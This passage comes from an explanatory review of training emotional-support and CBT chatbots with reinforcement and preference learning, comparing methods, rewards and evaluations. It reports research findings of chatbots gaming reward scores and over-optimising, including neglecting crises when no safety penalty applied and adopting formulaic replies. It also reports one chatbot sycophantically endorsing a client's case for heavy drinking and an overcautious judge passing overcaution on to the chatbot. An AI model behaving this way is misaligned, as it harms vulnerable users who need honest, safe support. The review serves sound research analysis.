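| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 82.4 and lost little on other tests. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

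Thinking helped with both algorithms, but much more with PPO. An LLM judge found that the PPO thinking model was better at recognising deep emotions and unmet needs, while the version without thinking was better at practical suggestions. Models without a plan also tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". The results don't show which algorithm is better, because PPO scored higher with thinking and GRPO scored higher without it, and the table gives only one figure for each version.

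The jump from 13.3 to 79.2 shows how much the model could improve, but without an SFT or DPO baseline, it doesn't show that the improvement required training on whole conversations. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce large gains, either. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, it raised the share of successful dialogues only from 32.31% to 34.62%.

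### What can "verifiable" mean for a simulated feeling?

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The word "verifiable" comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code, but no such check exists for whether a reply would comfort someone.

Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because it follows from explicit reasoning about the persona, the goal and the conversation so far. A reader can check whether the score fits that reasoning, which makes the reward easier to audit than a bare number from a reward model. But this check only shows that the simulated user is consistent with itself, and it can still react differently from a real user.

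RLVER also cites earlier work in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is some reason to use the scores to compare chatbots. Using them as a training reward is riskier, because the chatbot may learn to give responses that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly but that would annoy a person. RLVER's test could not reveal this problem because DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the reward and the test scores.

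Chatbots' scores depend heavily on how the simulated user is designed. A second, more reserved simulated user accepted 33.1% of the chatbot's support strategies, compared with 52.4% for the original. With this user, the best chatbot scored 59.6 instead of 79.2.

Training with the harder user produced a worse chatbot. The thinking model trained this way scored 66.4 when tested with the original user and 44.7 with the harder one, both lower than the scores of the model trained with the original user. The model without thinking reached only 19.8 with the original user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak chatbot too little to learn from. If nearly every attempt fails, the rewards barely distinguish a slightly better reply from a worse one.

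A happier user can also be the wrong goal. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes scenes in which the user pressures the chatbot, which should stay warm without giving way. Its simulator tracks the user's negative emotion and willingness to engage. Each scene has a realistic target for both, and the chatbot gets no extra credit for exceeding it. In the pressure scenes, the target is a less frustrated user who is still talking, not one who has got everything they asked for. The 15 models tested did well at comforting people but struggled to hold a boundary.

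*MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a better user simulator, then freezes it and uses it to train a conversational agent with GRPO. The simulator's thoughts and reactions also serve as feedback on the agent's individual replies.

### Rewarding a therapist's skills

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the skills that supervisors look for in a therapist, rather than the user's mood. It used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard instrument for judging CBT sessions. The scale rates 11 skills from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. These skills include setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding the patient and assigning homework.

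Two CBT-trained practitioners first rated sessions between simulated patients and various chatbots. They agreed too little on two skills, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, so Huang and colleagues left those out of the reward and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score the other nine. Across skills, Claude's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores, close to the 0.58 between the two practitioners.

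The judge also looks for four safety violations:

- Giving a medical opinion or recommending medication.
- Failing to address a crisis or an imminent risk.
- Failing to address abuse.
- Failing to address serious trouble with daily functioning.

If $c_i$ is the score for skill $i$ and $v$ is the number of kinds of violation in the session, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{c_i}{6} - 0.1\,v.$$

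Each simulated patient has a history, core beliefs such as "I am unlovable", coping habits, and a current situation and the thoughts it triggers. Huang and colleagues used a language model to expand 106 such profiles into 13,093. During training, a small model, Gemma3-4B, played the patients, with instructions to be hesitant and reveal deeper concerns gradually.

The chatbot, Qwen3-4B, held four sessions with each patient. Each session had five messages from each side. The judge scored each session as a whole, and GRPO reinforced the sessions that scored above the average for that patient. The run produced 17,920 sessions and cost about $700, mostly for the judge.

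### What the clinicians found

The two practitioners then rated 20 sessions from the untrained chatbot and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The table shows skill ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and the share of sessions with violations.

| Measure | Clinicians: before | Clinicians: after | LLM judge: before | LLM judge: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine skills | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
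| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Medical advice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crisis not addressed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Abuse not addressed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Poor functioning not addressed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average of four violations | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

An average skill of 0.57 corresponds to 3.4 on the original scale, a little better than satisfactory. This is stronger evidence than RLVER's because the clinicians' ratings improved, as well as those from the model that supplied the reward. But the clinicians still found a neglected crisis in a fifth of the sessions, twice the rate that the judge found.

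The two practitioners also co-wrote the paper. An outside clinician rated ten sessions from each version, again without knowing which was which, and found an even larger improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69.

### Why the safety penalty was needed

Huang and colleagues trained another copy of the chatbot with the penalty set to zero. Its average skill rose to 0.53, nearly as high as with the penalty. But its average violation rate, as scored by the LLM judge, was 0.43, compared with 0.13 with the penalty. The copy trained without the penalty failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions, compared with 10% with the penalty and 60% before any training.

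Huang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gamed the skill scores at the expense of safety, but the rise from 0.38 before training to 0.43 is too small to establish that. The experiment does show that the chatbot's CBT technique improved without making it safer. A chatbot can set an agenda and check the patient's understanding but still fail to respond to a remark about suicide, because none of the nine skills specifically requires it to.

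The size of the penalty is harder to interpret. In the printed formula, one extra point on one skill adds 0.17 to the reward, while a violation subtracts only 0.1, so the chatbot would gain by earning that point even if it neglected a crisis to do so. But according to the description of the training curve, the reward is a weighted average. If the nine skills are averaged, a violation cancels out about five points of skill. Averaging would also better explain why a penalty of 0.2 often made the total reward negative early in training. Anyone copying this reward would first need to determine whether the skills are averaged.

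The judge tends to be overcautious. It flagged 52 benchmark sessions for failing to address possible harm to the patient or others, and the experts agreed on only 21. It missed 5 of the 26 sessions the experts flagged. False alarms penalize some acceptable sessions, which is usually better than missing dangerous ones, but they also train the chatbot to be as overcautious as the judge.

### Five methods compared

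An appendix to *TherapyGym* compares GRPO with three other ways of improving the same chatbot. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning is worth the effort.

| Method | What it used | Nine rewarded skills | All 11 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | A two-sentence prompt | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| SFT | Human therapists' replies from a transcript collection | 0.147 | 0.140 |
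| DPO | The best and worst of four sessions per patient | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| Prompt optimisation | The judge's feedback, used to rewrite the prompt | 0.493 | 0.470 |
| GRPO | The judge's scores for new sessions | 0.593 | 0.611 |

All five versions started from the same Qwen3-4B model. Huang and colleagues tested them with the same patient distribution, session length, sampling settings and judge. DPO and GRPO also used the same therapist prompt and reward, and each learned from about 18,000 judged sessions.

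SFT made the chatbot worse, but it was trained on different data from DPO. Its examples came from transcripts of human therapists, who were not trying to score well on this scale in a ten-message session, so their replies were poor examples for this test. Fine-tuning on the best-scoring sessions, which DPO also learned from, would have been a fairer comparison. Without it, the table doesn't show how well SFT could have worked.

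GRPO's lead over DPO is more informative, but it doesn't show that whole conversations teach more than single replies, because both methods learned from whole conversations. The main difference is that DPO used a fixed set of sessions by the untrained chatbot, while GRPO kept learning from new sessions as the chatbot improved. Iterative DPO had a similar advantage over ordinary DPO when Zhang, Eack and Chen trained counselling models on single replies, so learning from new attempts may explain much of the benefit, whatever the length of the conversation. GRPO's lead might also have been smaller with other DPO settings, since the paper reports only one group of them.

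Prompt optimisation changed no parameters, yet it achieved about 73% of GRPO's gain on the rewarded skills and scored higher than GRPO on homework and on warmth and professionalism. The original prompt told the chatbot only to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, and didn't mention agendas, feedback or homework. Much of GRPO's gain over the untrained model may therefore come from learning what the scale rewards, which a better prompt can state.

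GRPO still had the highest averages, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that prompt optimisation used the same amount of computation as GRPO. Clinicians did not rate the SFT, DPO or prompt-optimised versions. All the figures in this comparison come from the judge whose scores guided GRPO.

### Other judges and other patients

Huang and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the chatbot had merely adapted to its judge. Two models that had played no part in the reward rescored 30 sessions from before training and 30 from after. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.76 with o3-mini, and from 0.31 to 0.79 with DeepSeek-R1.

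In another test, the researchers added CBT terms to 320 sessions without trying to improve the therapy. The average number of these terms per session rose from 1.87 to 6.38, but the judge's score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the replies longer didn't raise the score either. This rules out two easy ways to inflate the score, though the model could still have learned a subtler one during GRPO training.

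The trained chatbot also did well with two patient simulators it had not trained with. Its average score across all 11 skills rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with one and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other, and safety violations fell with both. Scores improved even on the two skills that the reward excluded; guided discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with the first simulator.

That last result could mean the chatbot learned CBT more broadly. But the original judge scored these sessions too, and the practitioners had agreed least about guided discovery. A judge that gives a well-organised session high marks for everything would produce the same pattern. The tests with new simulators make it unlikely that the chatbot learned only the habits of the patients Gemma simulated, but the new patients were still language models.

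### Which turn deserves the credit?

RLVER and *TherapyGym* give every reply in a conversation the same credit. If a session goes well overall, training reinforces even its clumsy replies. These errors partly cancel out over many conversations, but they slow learning.

For mathematics problems, researchers can sample several next steps from the same point and compare them. This is difficult for conversations because the user's second message depends on the chatbot's first, so four conversations with the same user soon diverge and their later replies no longer share a starting point. Sampling several replies at every turn would solve the problem, but the number of conversations would grow exponentially with the number of turns.

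Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, avoided branching by measuring progress at every turn. Their simulated users, adapted from EMPA, have three kinds of need: to feel understood, to receive emotional warmth, and to get help with moving forward. A judge updates the three needs after each reply, and $d_t$ is their combined distance from zero, where the user needs nothing more. A reply's immediate reward is the distance it removes, and its return also counts later progress, discounted by 5% per turn:

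$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t, \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} 0.95^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

Suppose the question about the sister comes in turn two, and the distance stays the same through turn five, then falls by 2 in turn six. The question's immediate reward is 0, but its return is $0.95^4 \times 2 = 1.63$.

The return also gives the replies in turns three to five credit for turn six, whether or not they helped. *MICA* therefore compares each return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations with that user. It also compares each immediate reward with those from all turns in the group, then averages the two comparisons to get the final credit. Questions that often lead to progress and replies that help immediately both get more credit.

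Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO, using the same simulated users and number of conversations for both. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | EMPA: untrained | EMPA: GRPO | EMPA: *MICA* | EQ-Bench: untrained | EQ-Bench: GRPO | EQ-Bench: *MICA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
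| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.7 |

*MICA* beat GRPO by 8 to 30 points on EMPA's long conversations. Both methods used the same progress measurements, but GRPO used only their total, so this is good evidence for rewarding each turn separately. A simpler method that also used turn-by-turn rewards scored 50.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, so for that model most of the advantage over GRPO came from rewarding each turn, and the rest came from how *MICA* combines immediate and delayed progress.

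The improvement on EQ-Bench was much smaller, between 1.3 and 4.2 points over the untrained models. The chatbots improved most in the kind of conversation they had practised. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two others changed the final EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on that particular judge. The method still requires a judge that can track a user's needs after every message, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain outside a simulation.

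Zhu and colleagues used the simulator's updates in a similar way, rewarding each turn for reducing the user's negative emotion and improving the relationship. Training with these rewards and one for the final outcome raised Qwen3-8B's score on EIBench from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended the conversation as they began it. It also raised the model's score by 12.4 points on SAGE, the test on which RLVER is based.

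### Sending credit back through a tree

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* does branch, but it limits the computation by using a tree search over support strategies, as Zhao and colleagues did. They turned their tree into separate pairs of replies, while Affective Flow trains on the paths through the tree, so the model can learn from a good outcome late in the conversation to favor the earlier choices that led to it.

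The method treats reward like water flowing through the branches. In the ideal case, the probability of choosing a strategy equals its share of all the reward that the chatbot can still reach:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{total reward of the endings reachable after } a}{\text{total reward of the endings reachable from } s}.$$

If the endings that follow a question have a total reward of 3 and those that follow advice total 1, the chatbot should ask the question 75% of the time and give advice the other 25%. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push it towards asking every time, so this objective should help reduce strategy bias. Training only approximates the rule, using estimated values for each point in the tree.

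On ESConv, the full method reached a strategy F1 of 63.6, compared with 55.1 without the flow rule and 53.5 without the search. Human judges preferred its conversations to GPT-4o's in 48.5% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties.

Training may not fully explain that preference. Before each reply, the finished system simulates several possible continuations and picks the strategy that leads to the best one. A model without special training might also improve if it could look ahead like this.

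The paper compares Affective Flow with versions that combine the same kind of search with SFT or DPO, which comes close to comparing whole paths with separate choices. Affective Flow separated strategies that led to good endings from those that led to bad ones more clearly than either version did. But this comparison used only the values assigned to the branches, and nobody judged whether the resulting conversations were more supportive.

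## What goes wrong when one fault or one score is optimised?

Preference training improves whatever the score measures or the preference pairs favour, and neither covers everything that matters in a supportive reply. If training goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the replies get worse. Training can also remove the fault it targets and introduce the opposite fault.

### How true quality rises and then falls

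To observe over-optimisation directly, researchers need to know the true quality of the replies at every stage of training, which would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a chatbot to score highly on a smaller model and tracked the gold model's scores for its replies.

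They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the chatbot's own replies, of the change in log-probability that DPO also uses:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

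$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the smaller reward model and its data. The score starts at 0 and peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. At $e$ times that distance, or about 2.7 times, it is back to 0. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, quality peaks at a distance of 2.7, and from 7.4 onwards the chatbot is worse than before training. Meanwhile, the smaller model's score keeps going up.

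Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Some human-labelled datasets for emotional support are smaller, such as Kim and colleagues' 675 pairs, though today's reward models start from much stronger language models.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The chatbot stayed closer to the reference model, but its quality at any given distance was no better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

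DPO can over-optimise too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts. When they let the models move far from the reference model, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, often peaking a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall. Zhang, Eack and Chen's win rate also rose and then fell when they trained on fixed counselling pairs, which fits this pattern.

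### The same curve in counselling

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found this rise and fall in a counselling chatbot. Their reward model learned from about 30,000 preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and it predicted 78% of test preferences correctly. They used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They measured quality separately with MindEval, in which the chatbot talks to simulated patients and an LLM judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

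The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The score on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language fell most, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

In one example, the counsellor asks whether the client managed to pause when they felt irritation building, and the client answers that it "kinda took over". The trained chatbot replies by recapping the client's week, praising them for noticing their triggers, bringing up a family brunch and listing three things to try.

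An "Okay" or a recap is harmless in a single reply, so a psychologist comparing two replies has little reason to object to it. It becomes a fault when most replies have it, and a preference pair can't show that. Baldo and colleagues also trained the chatbot on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies, so that the reward model's input would include any repetition, but the MindEval score still rose and then fell.

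### Giving in or confronting

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people change a habit, such as drinking, by working with their mixed feelings about it. Clients often argue against changing. A counsellor can respond badly by giving in (dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable) or by confronting (arguing, warning or lecturing). The recommended response is to "roll with resistance", which means acknowledging the client's position and their right to decide while keeping the possibility of change open.

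*Rolling With Resistance* tests whether training against one of these faults produces the other. An LLM judge scored replies from 0 to 3 on goal persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client came to discuss) and attunement (understanding the client's position and respecting their autonomy). Scores of 2 or more count as high.

| | High persistence | Low persistence |
|---|---|---|
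| High attunement | Rolling with resistance | Giving in |
| Low attunement | Confronting | Neither on course nor attuned |

The researchers took 452 moments of resistance from AnnoMI, a collection of 133 expert-annotated counselling demonstrations. They kept 142 of these for testing, all on topics that did not appear in training. For DPO, they built sets of preference pairs with chosen replies from the same pool of good ones. In one set of 499 pairs, every rejected reply gave in, and in another set of 527, every rejected reply was confrontational.

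Another LLM judge then compared each trained model's replies with the untrained model's for how well they maintained the goal and, separately, how well they respected the client's autonomy. A win rate of 0.50 means no difference.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt only | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| SFT on good replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO, rejecting replies that give in | 0.52 | 0.53 |
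| DPO, rejecting an even mix | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Training the chatbot to avoid confrontational replies made it more attuned but less persistent. Training it to avoid replies that gave in changed almost nothing, probably because it seldom gave in before this training. Of its sampled replies from before the training, 35% were confrontational and only 8.5% gave in.

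Raising the share of confrontational replies among the rejected ones from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points lowered persistence from 0.52 to 0.46, 0.42, 0.41 and finally 0.40, while attunement rose from 0.53 to 0.61. No mixture produced a clear gain in attunement without a loss of persistence.

The other two models also became less persistent when trained against confrontation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.39 for persistence and 0.51 for attunement, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.38 and 0.55. Persistence fell in all nine training runs, three for each model. Before training, Qwen2.5 was the most confrontational of the three, with 60% of its replies being confrontational, yet it gained almost no attunement.

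Lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.05 let the Qwen3-8B chatbot move further from the reference model. In a single run, persistence dropped to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73. This differs from Gao and colleagues' curve because attunement, the quality that training targeted, was still improving. The lowest beta would have looked best if only attunement had been tested.

### What caused the loss of persistence?

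The chosen replies may be partly responsible for the loss. The paper attributes it to preference optimisation, but SFT reduced persistence even more without using any rejected replies. The chosen replies needed to score only 2 out of 3 for persistence, while the untrained model already averaged 2.92 on the test. One chosen reply describes how much a client values their morning coffee and doesn't mention change. A chatbot that imitates such replies could easily become less persistent.

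The prompt is a strong baseline, since it raised attunement far more than DPO did. It added one sentence, an instruction to reflect the client's position without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. It therefore covered both goals, whereas the preference pairs targeted only confrontation. The prompt's advantage in persistence is less certain. Its score was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.53, so it may have reduced persistence as much as DPO did, or not at all.

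### Five or six beers

One exchange from the test illustrates the trade-off. A client says they don't drink a lot of beers in a row, only five or six over a whole evening. The untrained Qwen3-8B answers that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The version trained against confrontation answers, "That's a good point", and adds that what matters is how the drinking happens rather than the total amount.

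The untrained reply is somewhat confrontational because it corrects the client before showing any understanding of their point, but it keeps the drinking open for discussion. The trained reply agrees with the client's argument for not changing, gives them a new reason to believe it, and contains no question. It is also misleading, since the total amount a person drinks affects their health even if they drink slowly.

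A counsellor who rolled with resistance might say, "Pacing yourself matters to you. How do you feel the morning after five or six?" With that reply, the counsellor accepts the client's description without agreeing that there is no problem.

The judge lowered the persistence score only from 3 to 2. It was instructed to give 0 to a reply that simply endorses a client's harmful reasoning, and this reply comes close to doing that. The scores may understate how much less persistent the chatbot became.

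The change was usually less dramatic. The share of Qwen3's replies with directive phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31% to 22%, while the share with phrases that conceded a point or gave permission rose only from 10% to 11%. The chatbot mostly learned to push less. Some of that pushing had been needlessly bossy, but some had kept the conversation focused on the client's goal.

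### Why the model's own mistakes matter

The researchers first tried DPO with rejected replies from another model playing a bad counsellor. The chatbot learned to tell good replies from bad ones with about 80% accuracy on the training pairs, but its own replies hardly changed. When the rejected replies were confrontational, it scored 0.48 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement. Its behaviour changed only after they added on-policy negatives, bad replies the chatbot itself had produced.

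The DPO loss explains why this could happen. Suppose training reduces the share of users a chatbot insults from one in a million to one in 20 million, and the share it lectures from one in five to one in a hundred. Both kinds of reply become 20 times less likely, so they contribute equally to the margin in the loss, but users would notice only the second change. Bad replies from a script tend to be ones the chatbot would almost never write, so DPO can reduce its loss without changing what users see.

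*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reached a compatible conclusion for language models in general. Methods that sampled from the model being trained, or actively made some replies less likely, usually beat methods that did neither.

The motivational interviewing study is weaker evidence for on-policy negatives than it appears. Its appendix reports the same scores, 0.48 and 0.54, for a pilot run that made one pass through the data at half the learning rate of the later runs, and attributes the lack of change to too little training. The later runs used both on-policy negatives and stronger training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either.

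### How far to trust these results

All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle resistance differently. The test also covers only one reply at a time, so conceding a point in order to return to it later, as a counsellor may do, would count as a loss of persistence.

The win rates come from an LLM judge, but the researchers used models from three different families to write the scripted replies, label the data and judge the results. When they had another model relabel the training data, the results were almost the same, at 0.41 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement.

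Human agreement was much weaker. Three people with two years of counselling training each scored 96 replies, and their average kappa was 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for persistence. One of them gave pushy replies high persistence scores, although the scale is meant to separate persistence from pushiness. In direct comparisons, excluding ties, the majority of the three agreed with the judge 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. These results support the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

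### Training for several qualities at once

The motivational interviewing study recommends training against both faults, but persistence still fell to 0.42 when its rejected replies were an even mix of the two. Pairs that train against giving in can do little for a model that rarely gives in. The other two models also rarely gave in, so they supplied only 20 and 47 such pairs, too few for a proper test.

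*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* has stronger evidence for a method that uses a second score. It starts with ordinary DPO on pairs in which the chosen reply is more empathetic, then adjusts each pair using a reward model for safety. If $w$ and $v$ are the weights of empathy and safety, and $s$ is the safety score, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - v\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]}{w}\right).$$

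Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the more empathetic reply is one point less safe. At the start of training, the pair's influence on the update is 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the more empathetic reply is one point safer, the pair's influence is 0.73. The chatbot therefore learns most from pairs in which the more empathetic reply is also the safer one.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B in several ways and compared the resulting models on 600 messages from people seeking support. GPT-5 played 50 patients based on real people's survey answers, and the majority vote of these simulated patients decided which reply was better. Each figure is a model's average win rate against the others.

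| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| SFT for empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO for empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| DPO for empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Adding safety as a training goal lowered empathy by 16 points and raised safety by about 15. The model trained with DPO for empathy alone was still safer than the untrained model, so leaving safety out missed a possible improvement but didn't make the chatbot more dangerous. When training targeted four or five therapeutic qualities plus safety, the difference in safety from the untrained model was no longer statistically significant. Each added goal seems to limit how much the others can improve.

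GPT-5 ranked the training replies and also judged the test. Clinicians preferred a version trained for six qualities to the untrained model, but they did not compare it with the version trained with DPO for empathy alone. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from GPT-5's judgement.

The weight given to each reward also matters. In a live test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, added a reward for replies likely to receive a heart reaction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% and the chatbot began saying "bye" in the middle of conversations. With a weight of 0.1, reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before, which would be a serious loss in a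 supportive chatbot.

Using fixed weights means assuming that the same balance suits every moment of a conversation. Huang and colleagues added their criteria, which change with each turn, to the RLVER and *MICA* training methods. Scores improved on three empathy tests under three LLM judges, most of all in long conversations. Their evidence doesn't include ratings from people seeking support.

### Penalising new faults as they appear

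Baldo and colleagues kept their reward model but added penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one to a list. A smaller model checked every reply against the list, and each fault it found subtracted 0.5 from the reward. The list eventually included 20 faults, such as asking several questions at once and giving unrequested lectures on psychology.

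With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 without them. Two other LLM judges also favoured the version with penalties. The score still fell after its peak, so the penalties reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Stopping training at the peak is a simpler way to get part of this benefit. Late in training, the penalised chatbot scored only 0.15 points higher than the best version trained without penalties, and nearly half of that gain came from more natural language. Its score for the therapeutic relationship was almost the same, 3.79 against 3.76. Some of the penalties target excessive reassurance or reflection, which are useful in moderation, so it is encouraging that this score didn't fall, although no people rated the conversations.

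Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They retrained it with about 15,000 added pairs that contrasted replies showing the known faults with good replies free of them. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, and the chatbot's MindEval score still rose and then fell. Most of the faults that appeared this time were new.

### Controlling length

In the Echo-N1 project, one reward model drove replies to the maximum length. Zhang and colleagues found training more stable when replies received a yes-or-no reward for beating a reference answer. A reply that already beats the reference gets no extra reward for being longer.

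Developers can also subtract points for length directly, but this may cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty on a small Llama model trained with GRPO on general prompts. The strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages careful qualifications because they add length.

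A penalty on length could also push a supportive chatbot towards telling people they were right, because it takes more words to disagree kindly. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people describing conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the message. Lamparth and colleagues found that their own length penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy, but they did not test it on a chatbot trained for emotional support.

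## Do human raters agree on which supportive reply is better?

Penalties for length or repetition don't help if the preference labels are unreliable. In the motivational interviewing study, human raters scoring the same replies agreed much more about attunement than about persistence, so agreement depends heavily on the question raters are asked.

### Four sets of questions about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and LLM judges rated 50 conversations from each of four datasets, using each dataset's own questions. People wrote all the supportive replies. The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings.

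The kappa in this study gives more weight to large disagreements, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Average kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats about a bad experience | 3 | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | Replies to mental health posts on Reddit | 3 | 0.46 |
| Lend an Ear | Longer chats about a problem at work | 6 | 0.55 |
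| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a stranger's recorded story | 9 | 0.60 |

The last framework's lead is less impressive than it looks. Experts answered nine separate questions about a reply, such as whether it would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted or seen. Their answers to eight of the nine overlapped heavily, so they may have been repeating one overall impression.

Agreement varied more between questions than between frameworks. This table shows some of the 21 questions. The LLM judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last two columns compare each group with the median of the three experts.

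| Question | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | LLM with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Does it explore the person's experience? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Would it make the person feel validated? | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Does it show understanding of their feelings? (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Does it dismiss their emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
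| Does it communicate understanding? (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Experts agree well about features they can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, but less about whether a reply shows understanding. In preference training, raters usually choose which reply is better overall, which is closer to judging whether a reply shows understanding.

The experts might have agreed more with more training. Kumar and colleagues gave them only a brief overview, whereas communication researchers normally train raters together until they reach a set level of agreement.

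### Generous crowd workers

Kumar and colleagues report that agreement between crowd workers and experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. Their discussion gives the median as 0.20, but their detailed results are consistent with 0.33. Those results also include one kappa of 0.70, which is above the reported range. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

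EPITOME's raters had an hour of training, but they still found strong communication of understanding in 50% of the conversations, while the experts found it in 20%. Averaging several crowd workers' scores didn't close the gap either.

Generous scoring alone would do little harm to preference training, which depends only on the difference between two replies. But it does lower kappa, so the crowd's kappa might be somewhat higher if both groups compared pairs of replies.

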